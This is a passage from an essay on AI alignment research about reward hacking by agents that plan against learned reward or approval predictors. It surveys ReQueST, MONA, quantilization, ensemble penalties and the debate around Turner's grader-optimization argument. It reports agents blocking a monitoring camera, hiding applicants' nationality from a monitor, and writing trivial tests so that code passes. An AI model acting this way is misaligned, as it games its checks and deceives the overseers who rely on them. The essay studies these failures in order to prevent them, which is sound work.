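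In another version, the distance between two red blocks determined an ordinary agent's reward, and the agent pushed the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, because contractors had given low ratings to imagined clips of it coming near the blocks. This worked because anyone could see what was wrong with touching them. ReQueST corrects the predictor's errors if the person can recognize them, but a robot holding its empty hand in front of an object would still get a good rating.

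### Faster questions, with reasons

Later methods try to learn more from each question. In *MoP-RL*, described in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), people compare pairs of imagined rollouts. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) describes a system that also designs the environment. It starts with several preferences the person might have, then creates a map on which those preferences would lead to different routes. This improved reward learning in a grid world and in navigation on real street maps.

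*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, the most direct successor to ReQueST, and tests both methods with real users on the car-racing game. ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computation to find each 50-step clip, so the user waited about four hours for its safest and best-scoring model, on top of 102 minutes of labeling. With DROPJ, the user drives inside the world model for five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The system cuts the drives into clips, and the user compares 500 pairs in about 66 minutes.

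In DROPJ, users also label whether each clip is safe. If only one clip in a pair is safe, the predictor is trained to give it a probability of 1 of being preferred. If both are safe, the predictor is trained to give the user's choice a probability of 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A probability of 1 pushes the difference as high as training allows, so safety affects the reward more than speed does.

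Over ten test drives per model, the car spent significantly less time off the road than cars trained on the same kind of comparison without safety answers. It also slowed down for turns and covered less new road. The method still worked when Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about which safe clip was better. But extra weight on safety judgments makes mistakes in them more damaging, and the method broke down once more than about 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong.

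DROPJ saves time partly by omitting ReQueST's search for behavior that the reward model overrates. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that the user's drives were more varied than ReQueST's clips, and they suggest that the few situations only ReQueST covered were probably too rare to matter. But a planner that maximizes the predicted score can make such situations common, even if they are rare in ordinary driving. Kazantzidis and colleagues mention a sensible compromise of training on the user's drives first and then running one or more rounds of ReQueST's search.

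### Asking whether a rollout is possible

These questions are about the quality of behavior, so we can't rely on them to fix the world model. They may make its errors more harmful. Suppose a maze-solving agent imagines two routes. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three because it passes through a wall. A person asked which route is better may choose the shorter one.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, ask which route is more realistic instead. They use the answers to train the world model itself, through

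$$P(\tau_1 \text{ looks more realistic than } \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\ell(\tau_1) - \ell(\tau_2)\big)$$

where $\ell(\tau)$ is the log-probability that the world model gives to the rollout's transitions. An answer against the route through the wall makes the model less likely to predict that the agent can pass.

Each comparison gives little information about the world, so training a model from scratch took around a million comparisons to match what it could learn from 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW needs fewer because it starts with a trained model and concentrates its comparisons where an ensemble of world models disagrees. On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly.

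A program that knew the true rules answered the questions, so these results don't show how well people would answer them. People should easily spot an agent walking through a wall, but would find a false grasp like the one with the banana much harder to spot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only obvious violations, and tested on small puzzles and simple control tasks rather than robot video.

### Distrusting uncertain scores

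Disagreement among models can guide an agent's choices as well as the questions people answer. A designer trains several predictors and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from their average score:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{cautious}}(\tau) = \bar{R}(\tau) - k\,s(\tau)$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the mean score, $s$ is the standard deviation across the predictors, and $k$ sets the degree of caution. Predictors trained on the same data should give similar scores to familiar behavior and different scores to unfamiliar behavior. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a penalty of this form, with its own measure of uncertainty, to choose among a language model's answers.

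Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ averages over the predictors' possible scores $r$. The formula gives the ordinary mean when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is close to zero. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. The designer's choice of rule therefore determines how much weight the most pessimistic predictor gets.

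All these rules fail if the predictors share an error. Suppose three predictors score plans in the kitchen, with $k = 1$. They give plan A, the red mug near the edge of the shelf, scores of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. Their scores for plan C, the orange mug, depend on how many of them confuse the colors. (The numbers are invented.)

| Predictors that confuse orange with red | Scores for C | Cautious score for A | Cautious score for C |
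|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the three | 0.95, 0.93, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| All three | 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

If one of the three predictions differs from the others, the penalty rules out the orange mug. If all three are wrong in the same way, there is almost no disagreement to penalize, and the robot fetches the wrong mug.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the scores alone can solve this. Let $q$ be the true quality of some behavior and $e_j$ the error of predictor $j$. For any number $h$,

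$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

so the scores are exactly the same whether the behavior is better by $h$ or every predictor overrates it by $h$. To tell these cases apart, the designer needs outside evidence, such as a measurement of which drawer moved.

Partly shared errors also limit what averaging can do. If $J$ predictors have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is

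$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four language-model judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

Ensembles helped somewhat in practice. In another test, judges chose among 32 answers that a small language model had written to each of 120 math problems. For 44 problems, at least one answer was correct. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 9 problems. Averaging five judges' scores gave 12, and adding an uncertainty penalty gave 13. The difference between 12 and 13 is too small to mean anything.

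That evidence all comes from text. For robots, Robometer and RoboReward are an obvious pair to combine in an ensemble, but both build on the same family of vision-language models. Luo and colleagues found that both rewarded opening the wrong drawer, so their agreement would have made the mistake look safe. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the same warning about language models, where designers often train all the predictors in an ensemble from one base model. Choosing predictors with different base models is a partial remedy, though they may still have learned from similar data.

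The same penalty can make an agent avoid situations where several world models disagree. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. Without the penalty, the policy earned more reward in imagination but visited more situations where the world models' predictions were uncertain. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated rewards but also lowered the imagined reward. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a similar ensemble and found that disagreement correctly ranked predictions by error but understated the size of the errors. A penalty based on the size of the disagreement may therefore be too small.

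Ensemble disagreement can also miss errors in long rollouts. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes an earlier finding about world models that predict compressed features. As a rollout drifts away from reality, the models' predictions may all return toward familiar situations, so they disagree less while the error grows. HaWMPO's detector, which discounts unreliable video, learned from real recordings, which provide outside evidence that an ensemble lacks.

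Even when pessimism works as intended, it discourages new solutions along with exploits, because it penalizes unfamiliar behavior. Asking a person about an uncertain rollout, as ReQueST and RENEW do, takes more effort but can reveal whether it shows a new solution or an exploit.

### Optimizing less

A designer can also limit how much the agent optimizes the score, usually with a KL penalty or early stopping. This reduces the damage from errors in the predictor, the world model or the person's judgment without correcting them. On the drawer task, however, stopping sooner would have prevented successes as well as failures.

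Staying close to a reference policy early in training may not prevent reward hacking later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data can increase reward hacking when a language model later trains on new data.

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, puts a firmer limit on rare disasters. The agent starts with a distribution of plans that the designer trusts, such as those of a policy that imitates people. It ranks those plans by predicted score, then picks at random from the best fraction $q$ instead of taking the top one.

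Suppose an imitation policy produces 1,000 plans with equal probability. The predictor ranks 999 of them correctly, and their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining plan has the highest predicted score but a true value of −10, perhaps because the robot breaks the shelf.

| The agent chooses from | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 0.1% | 0.49 |
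| The top 10% | 1% | 0.84 |
| The top 1% | 10% | −0.10 |
| The top plan only | 100% | −10 |

Choosing at random from the top 10% of plans gives most of the benefit of optimization with only a small chance of disaster. However, the agent often passes over the best plan that doesn't exploit the predictor's errors. Even if the predictor had no errors, this agent would average about 0.95 instead of 1.

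A quantilizer multiplies the probability of any plan by at most $1/q$. A KL penalty offers no such guarantee, because KL divergence is an average over all plans. Sampling from the top 10% gives a divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3. A policy with the same divergence could choose the disaster 43% of the time if the predictor scored it far enough above everything else.

The same factor also limits good behavior. With $q = 10\%$, if the imitation policy completes a task in 1% of attempts, the quantilizer can complete it in at most 10%, so quantilization is little help in finding solutions that people rarely produce. Small risks also add up. If each choice independently has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one in 100 choices is 63%.

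Quantilization also gives weak protection against common errors. The drawer policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts before any training on a learned reward. Multiplying that rate by ten gives a limit above 100%, so the limit provides no protection. If the predictor ranks wrong-drawer attempts near the top, a quantilizer will choose them often.

DREAMSTEER is the closest thing to a test of limited search with a visual predictor and a learned world model. Picking the best of thirteen plans sampled from a trusted policy makes any plan at most 13 times as likely as it was under that policy, but most of DREAMSTEER's candidates are stock movements, so this bound doesn't apply to it directly. Its success on a real robot arm shows that limited search can be useful, but the experiment didn't test whether the limit prevents rare disasters.

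### Rewarding one step at a time

Some exploits take several steps. An agent might block a camera now because it will collect more reward later, when nobody can see what it is doing. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for this by training each step only on its own reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." In state $s$, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

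$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also add the rewards that the agent goes on to receive. With MONA, the agent can still make long plans, but only because an overseer approves of their early steps. Christiano's Arthur worked on much the same principle.

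Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

| Task | What ordinary training taught the agent |
|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text | To hide the nationality in the tone of the summary |
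| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera, which ends the task when it sees the box go in | To block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole |

The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, and the third was a small grid world. In the loan task, the applicant's nationality always indicated the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one.

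MONA prevented all three exploits without extra supervision. In the programming task, its agent earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the loan task, its agent made about as many correct decisions as an agent can make without using nationality. The overseer didn't need to recognize the exploits, because the agent gained nothing from preparing for a later reward.

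This protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the decision-maker read each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality, because this improved the copy's decisions. They conclude that approval should reflect whether an action looks sensible to the overseer rather than what happened after it.

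If an approval predictor rates the final frames of an imagined rollout, the agent gets credit for any sequence of actions that leads to them, including one that blocks a camera. Farquhar and colleagues say that approval based on simulated outcomes loses most of MONA's benefits, though the agent still has no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. They raise the same objection to rating behavior in hindsight, which helped customers see through the shopping chatbot. Showing overseers more consequences helps them judge a single action, but it also rewards the agent for multi-step plans that they may not understand.

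MONA also does not address errors within a single step. If the robot's whole attempt at the drawer counts as one step, a predictor that overrates the wrong drawer will still reward the robot for choosing it. Designers can shorten the steps, but then the overseer has to judge small movements whose purpose may not be obvious.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Because of this drawback, they don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes people can still mostly detect and correct.

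In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of poor overseer foresight by adding random noise to the approval and letting the agent optimize over more than one step. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but too long a horizon led it to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, an intermediate horizon gave good performance without the exploit. A designer would have to find that horizon without knowing in advance what the exploit would be.

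*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the ideal overseer in this grid world with a learned one. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera in 91.5% of runs, while MONA never did with either overseer. But the MONA agent did what the designers intended in 99.9% of runs with the ideal overseer and only 11.9% with the learned one. In most of the latter runs, it was harmless because it didn't do the task. Part of the learned overseer had also been trained specifically to recognize the exploit, an advantage that a real overseer might lack. The overseer judged positions and actions in a grid, so the experiment doesn't show how MONA would work with a visual reward model or a learned video world.

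## Does an agent that maximizes predicted approval share human values?

Quantilization, KL penalties and MONA are all designed on the assumption that an agent will exploit its score if it can. An agent that cared about the same things as its overseer would need fewer safeguards, and there is a reasonable case that using predicted approval as the reward could produce one.

The case that it does rests on the knowledge in vision-language models (VLMs). They have learned from so much human writing and photography that they can explain why a robot shouldn't secretly replace a broken vase or serve toast to someone with a wheat allergy. A world model trained mainly on video might accurately predict how a vase will shatter but contain little about why anyone would mind. Using a VLM to predict approval can supply that knowledge through the reward. When the world model predicts that a plan will break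 the vase, the score drops and the robot chooses another plan, without anyone having to write a rule about vases.

The easiest of Christiano's three ways to define approval is to ask for Hugh's opinion in ordinary language. On Arbital, he describes this as the case in which people share all of their concepts with their machines. He expected real systems to share only some of our concepts, and some more reliably than others. That fits today's visual reward models, which are decent at judging whether a robot picked up the right object but poor at judging how well it used a tool. These models are improving, though, and could come to model human values very accurately.

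### Knowing, being scored and caring

A con artist knows that people hate being deceived, an employee whose phone calls are monitored is scored on honesty, and someone who returns extra change to a shop when nobody is watching cares about honesty. If all three took monitored calls, it may be impossible to tell them apart by listening while the monitoring lasts.

A planning agent's knowledge of human values is in its approval predictor, which scores the agent. We can tell whether the agent also cares about what the overseer cares about only when the score and the overseer's wishes differ. For example, suppose the robot that was asked for the red mug has a world model that represents the mugs' colors perfectly, but an approval predictor that confuses orange with red. The robot still puts the orange mug on the shelf, because it chooses actions using only the score, even though the system contains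 everything needed to avoid the mistake. A robot that cared about its owner's request would take the red mug and accept the lower score.

So improving the approval predictor's knowledge makes such cases rarer, but the agent still does the same thing when one comes up. How much this matters depends on how hard the agent searches for them.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that agents that maximize predicted approval search very hard for plans that the evaluator mistakenly rates highly. His two essays on this, one written with Garrett Baker, use a parable about a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first child value-child and the second evaluation-child.

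At first, both boys study and both mothers relax. As evaluation-child gets to know his mother better, his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on him. He does a bit less homework and hangs around the gym. When he is much smarter, he works out that if he writes a certain string of scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother gives a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He then loses interest in school, while value-child, who is just as smart by now, keeps working hard.

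Turner's name for what evaluation-child does is grader optimization. The argument against building agents that do it goes roughly like this:

1. The agent's main aim is to find plans that an evaluator scores highly.
2. Any evaluator that people can build will overrate some plans.
3. If the agent can choose from enough plans, some overrated ones will score higher than every plan that does what the designers wanted.
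4. A capable agent will find those plans and carry them out, because they serve its aim better than the good plans do.
5. Therefore, the more capable the agent becomes, the less its behavior will have to do with what the evaluator was supposed to measure.

The usual objection to the claim about evaluators is that checking a plan is easier than inventing one, so a good enough evaluator could keep up with the agent. Turner replies that checking isn't easier when the agent knows how the evaluator works and designs the plan to get past it. He gave a probability of about 95% that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% that this will remain true if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the agent.

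Turner thinks simple goals don't help either. An evaluator for planting flowers or petting dogs seems no easier to secure than one for human values in general, since the agent can look for plans that fool the evaluator instead of plans that achieve the goal. He takes this as a sign that the problem comes from the design and not from the complexity of what people want. He allows one exception, an evaluator that gives 1 to a single exact sequence of movements and 0 to everything else. It can't be fooled, but whoever wrote it had to know the right plan already.

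For example, a robot that chooses among ten movements at each of twenty steps has $10^{20}$ possible plans. If only one in a trillion badly fools the evaluator, there are still a hundred million such plans.

The agent can do all of this without tampering with the evaluator, which can be a fixed mathematical function, or the rating that Albert Einstein would have given the plan after thinking about it for a while. Scoring plans with the present evaluator therefore removes the incentive to edit it but does not address Turner's objection. Evaluation-child consults his present model of his mother, and he fools that model.

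Value-child can make mistakes too. The commenter tailcalled suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that this could happen. For him, the important difference is that value-child tries to avoid plans that only seem to involve hard work, whereas evaluation-child wants to find whatever gets the highest rating.

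This difference is hard to pin down in code. Commenters on the essays compared two small programs. One chooses plans by how many diamonds the agent's world model predicts they would produce, and the other by what a diamond evaluator would output. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that both programs rely on a learned prediction, and that a sufficiently wide search could exploit errors in either. Turner admitted he was somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line, which was why he had relied on examples.

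### Rewards that only train

Turner exempts rewards that people use only during training. It may seem odd to object so strongly to an agent that aims at high scores and not to one whose training consisted of getting them. The reason is in how training uses the score. In its simplest form, a reinforcement learning update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

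where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\eta$ is the step size, and $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better than usual the score was. The gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make action $a$ more likely after observation $o$. The score only sets how far to move, and whether forward or back. The policy doesn't need to receive the score as an input or represent it anywhere. Turner's picture is of reward as a chisel that shapes the agent, and a statue needn't want anything to do with chisels.

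Charles Foster, who defended much of Turner's position in the comments, gave the backflip experiment as an example. He thought the network learned something like "do a backflip" rather than "find out what the raters would call a backflip and do that."

You can tell the cases apart by deleting the approval predictor after training. The backflipping robot behaves as before, but DREAMSTEER can no longer choose between its thirteen movements.

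The exemption covers the agent's aim, though, and says nothing about whether the agent learned the right thing. The policies that trained on Robometer's scores had no aim of pleasing Robometer, and they still opened the wrong drawer more often afterward. Training is itself a search for behavior that scores well. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organization FAR AI, rates various training schemes by how likely the main system is to exploit the models that help train it. It puts reinforcement learning on a learned reward at high risk, because the incentive to exploit is high, and plain imitation at low to medium. (The ratings are openly subjective.)

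But training can strengthen only behavior that the policy happens to try. An agent that aims at the score could use its knowledge of the evaluator to work out a trick that nobody has seen it attempt, as evaluation-child does with the blackboard.

A trained policy might not stay on the harmless side of this distinction. If it is capable enough to model its evaluator, it might learn to pursue the score. Christiano noted in 2014 that agents selected for getting high approval in tests need not maximize approval in general, just as humans don't reliably maximize their number of descendants. He listed this as a difficulty in building an approval-directed agent by trial and error. In Turner's view, a value-child can be trained only because of this same gap between reward and motive.

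### When there are few options

The objection also weakens when the agent has few actions to choose from. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of plans are badly overrated and the agent considers $N$ independent ones, the chance that it meets at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

If one plan in a million is bad, an agent that considers thirteen plans has a 0.0013% chance of encountering a bad one, while an agent that considers ten million almost certainly will. Turner accepts that the problem "should be pretty tame" for an agent with a small set of actions.

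Turner applies this to Christiano's Arthur, who chooses among single actions instead of whole plans and so has far fewer options to search. But if a single action can be writing 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, Arthur still has $10^{800}$ possible texts to choose from. Most are gibberish, but Turner expects a smart agent to find some that fool the overseer.

Limiting the number of options protects against errors only when errors are rare. At the drawer policy's initial error rate of 14.1%, thirteen independent attempts would include at least one wrong drawer 86% of the time.

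Sorting the systems with visual rewards by these two conditions gives the following:

| System | What the score does when the agent acts | Does Turner's objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The SmartVault's planner | The planner searches for the actions with the best predicted verdict | Yes, in full |
| ReQueST's agent | The agent plans for the highest predicted reward in a learned world model | Yes, though its tasks offered little to exploit |
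| DREAMSTEER | The robot takes the best-scored of thirteen short movements | In form, but with little force |
| Policies trained on Robometer, on RoboReward or in generated video | Nothing | No, though training can still teach them the evaluator's errors |

DREAMSTEER's candidates come from π0 and a fixed list, neither of which depends on how VLAC will score them. This makes DREAMSTEER very different from evaluation-child. It would be more similar if its designers let it compose long plans and revise them to raise the score. World Action Planner is already slightly more similar, since its VLM edits the plan as well as ranking the results.

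Turner's argument is mainly about agents that nobody has built yet. The errors researchers have measured in robots come from selection by training or selection from short lists of candidates, and they would occur whether or not Turner is right about what a highly capable agent would look for.

### Approving the agent's thoughts

Eight years before Turner's essays, Christiano considered agents that exploit their overseer's mistakes. His answer was to make the agent, Arthur, approval-directed in his internal decisions too. Arthur would perform a calculation because his overseer, Hugh, would approve of it, not because it would help Arthur get a high rating.

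To find the scribbles, evaluation-child had to study his mother's weaknesses, work out how she judges things, and then search for something that would make her judgment fail. If she could have rated each of those thoughts, she would have stopped him at the first one. Likewise, an internally approval-directed Arthur never starts the search that would turn up the trick. In Arbital's phrase, actions that win reported approval without real approval don't win "approval for approved reasons."

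This answers the part of Turner's argument about the agent looking for errors, but it helps less with errors the agent can run into without looking. The kitchen robot reaches for the orange mug through ordinary steps (find the mug, grasp it, lift it), and an overseer who reviewed them without seeing the mug's true color would approve of every one.

The idea also requires many more ratings, because Arthur has to predict Hugh's opinion of each internal step, and making that prediction takes further steps that seem to need approval as well. Christiano proposes to end this regress by having the lowest-level steps run simply because a programmer wrote them or a simple learned rule recommends them, much as a computer moves a number between registers without evaluating whether this serves its goals. He admitted that data might also be a problem, because the world contains far more examples of cause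 and effect than of what a given user approves of.

Above all, a person has to be able to read the agent's internal steps. Hugh, the human overseer in Christiano's proposal, can object to "look for a weakness in Hugh's judgment" if the step is written in those words. In a robot with a video world model, the steps are operations on thousands of numbers, and no visual reward model can predict whether a person would approve of them. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behavior inside it.

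### Values can miss as well

Shah accepted much of Turner's analysis but disputed the conclusion that designers should give up on such agents. Turner had assumed that the mother succeeds in giving value-child the right values. Shah asked how she did it, and why she didn't end up with almost-value-child, who values challenging work, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

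The same can happen when a trainer wants an agent to value diamonds. If the trainer rewards the agent for producing pictures of diamonds, mistaking them for real ones, the agent may come to value the pictures. Or the trainer may reward the agent when it thinks about making pretty, transparent rocks, because those thoughts have led to diamonds so far, and much later the agent covers everything with clear quartz. In both cases, the agent sincerely pursues a value slightly different from the intended one, with no evaluator to fool.

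Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. People love their mothers for years without an exactly correct specification of what that means. If an agent that favors diamonds failed in some situations to look for a way to make more, it would only make somewhat fewer diamonds. Flaws in an evaluator matter more because the agent uses all its intelligence to get a high rating from it. The agent's values guide its search, so no part of the agent is searching for flaws in them.

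Shah didn't think this helped with the mistakes that worried him. A missing detail may be harmless, but a goal of getting pictures of diamonds is a different kind of mistake, and a capable agent would use all its abilities to pursue it.

Foster then made the most careful case for Turner's side. Each design needs training to give the agent the intended motive. An agent that aims at high scores also needs an evaluator that nobody can exploit. So for that agent,

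$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{right motive}) \times P(\text{evaluator holds up} \mid \text{right motive})$$

while an agent with its own values needs only the first factor. With invented figures of 50% and 20%, that makes 10% against 50%.

Shah replied, in effect, that the second factor may be close to 1. To give an agent the right values, a trainer must be able to tell good plans from plans that only look good. Otherwise the trainer will reward the wrong ones, as with the pictures of diamonds. Someone with that ability could also build a robust evaluator. If so, either both designs work or neither does. Shah granted that the argument was loose, and that an 80% solution might be enough to instill values while an evaluator would need 99%.

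By the end, both agreed that the answer wasn't obvious. Foster still leaned toward agents with values of their own. If people could read an approval-maximizing agent's reasons, they could reject any plan it had chosen for its effect on the evaluator. But the agent would still want to fool them, and they would have to stop it every time. Shah leaned the other way for tasks where people don't yet know what they want. An evaluator that is unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give its highest rating to a plan that helps it decide. It's harder to see how to build that into an agent that just values diamonds.

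Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, doubted that having values of one's own is as safe as Turner suggested. He argued that humans, the best example of such agents, regularly talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies even though they consider only a few ideas at a time. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might run into dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner replied that other people had optimized most of these ideas to win converts. Dai thought many of the ideas came from people who were honestly trying to answer hard questions.

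I think Shah's objection is the most damaging to Turner's advice, because nobody in the exchange could describe a reliable way to instill a value.

 

It does nothing to make evaluators safer, though. If it is right, both designs are waiting for the same missing skill.

### Knowing where the evaluator is wrong

A planner might also protect itself from errors in its evaluator. People know that their judgment has weak spots, and they avoid situations that exploit them, for instance by not shopping while hungry. Foster pointed out that a planner that simply maximizes a score predicts the results of carrying out a given plan, but not the results of choosing plans in a given way. If it did, it would predict that searching every possible plan for the highest score would turn up one that fools the evaluator. It could then search less widely.

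Another commenter made this more precise by supposing that the agent treats its evaluator as a rough estimate of some ideal standard. When the agent considers the plan "search everything and take whatever my evaluator rates highest," the evaluator predicts that the result would score well on the estimate but badly on the ideal standard, so the agent rejects the plan. By the same reasoning, it would welcome a better evaluator.

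This works only for an agent that wants to do well by the ideal standard. In symbols, such an agent chooses

$$\arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}\big[V(p) \mid \hat{R}(p),\, K\big] \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \arg\max_p \; \hat{R}(p)$$

where $p$ is a plan, $V$ is what the overseer really wants, $\hat{R}$ is the predicted approval, and $K$ is what the agent knows about the predictor's faults. In the left-hand rule, the score is evidence about something else. A kitchen robot that follows it and learns that its predictor confuses orange with red will discount high scores for orange mugs. In the right-hand rule, the score is the goal, and the same discovery is at best useless to the owner and at worst a tip about where high scores are to be had.

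Shah argued that any agent that reflects on its own evaluator would try to avoid errors in it, just as an agent that values diamonds would worry about how many impurities a diamond can contain. Foster answered that this depends on why the agent is reflecting. An agent that wants its plans to turn out well will fix the evaluator's mistaken predictions, while one that wants high evaluations will study how the evaluator makes predictions in order to exploit them. Foster seems right, and this means that being aware of an evaluator's faults can't replace caring about what the evaluator was meant to measure.

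Even the left-hand rule can fail under a wide search, because it relies on $K$, the agent's own estimate of where the predictor goes wrong, and the search will favor plans for which that estimate is too generous. HaWMPO's discount for unreliable video and the penalties for disagreement among predictors are simple attempts at the same correction and have the same weakness.

### The proud man and his friend

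In March 2026, Steven Byrnes gave an example of someone who is guided by imagined approval and doesn't try to cheat it. A man takes pride in being honest, and he would love to be praised by Hugh, a friend he greatly admires who also prizes honesty. He could probably get that praise by tricking Hugh into thinking him more honest than he is. But as he considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This makes the plan feel bad now, so he drops it, even though the real Hugh would be impressed later.

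Byrnes explains this with the hypothesis that the brain's innate reward function includes a component he calls Approval Reward. It gives people a small burst of good feeling when they think of themselves as someone the people they admire would approve of. The feeling depends on what the person is thinking, not on what they have done or whether anybody is watching. Byrnes points out that some people stick to a virtue when they are sure nobody will ever find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it.

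A visual reward model scores frames, so two plans that lead to the same frames get the same score, whatever the agent intended.

Like evaluation-child, the man consults an imagined judge before acting. But his imagined friend also judges his attempts to get around the friend's judgment, much as Christiano wanted Hugh to approve of Arthur's thoughts. This check doesn't always work, because people are good at describing a selfish plan to themselves in flattering terms. Turner gives the example of someone who wants a golden laptop and reflects on how the purchase will stimulate the economy. Byrnes acknowledges that the man may still decide to deceive Hugh.

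Still, the example shows that the arrangement, previously only plausible in theory, can exist in a mind capable of running a company or doing physics.

A commenter objected that nothing seems to keep imagined approval accurate. If the Hugh in the man's head comes to approve of something that isn't good, no feedback will correct him. The admired person may be long dead or a cartoon character, and Byrnes himself says that what counts is what the man believes about his idol, not what the idol is like. Arbital suggests a partial remedy. When the stakes are high, the real Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur also asks when he only thinks he knows. This restores real feedback, but the agent could then influence the person who gives it.

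The same commenter doubted how much the human example proves, since people with good values may be safe partly because their intelligence is limited. Somebody could copy an AI's design and remove any such limit.

Byrnes replied that he was not proposing a plan for aligning AI and didn't have one. He studies how human motives work as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds, and their airplane didn't look much like a bird. He hasn't said how an engineer would build Approval Reward into a machine, and he says nobody yet understands the part of the brain's reward function that makes kindness feel good.

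### Rewards that learn from the user

Silver and Sutton (2025) are more optimistic. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert judges an action without seeing its results. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert underrates.

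They prefer rewards grounded in measurable consequences. If a user types "improve my fitness," the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. People's reactions can also count if they come afterward. For example, a person's reaction to a cake they have eaten is a better source of reward than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

A neural network would turn these signals into a reward, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimization, which can be written as

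$$\max_w \; F(\pi_w) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_w(x_t)\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the signals at time $t$, $w$ for the parameters of the reward network $r_w$, $\pi_w$ for the policy that maximizes that reward, and $F$ for the user's feedback on how the policy behaves. Most of the learning happens at the lower level, so the agent can learn a lot from a little human feedback. The paper also suggests giving the agent a world model to plan with, which would predict the user's heart rate, sleep, future conversation and the reward itself. The agent would then plan to maximize the user's predicted satisfaction.

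Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in letting human feedback change the reward. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the feedback would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system, but add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment." They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods.

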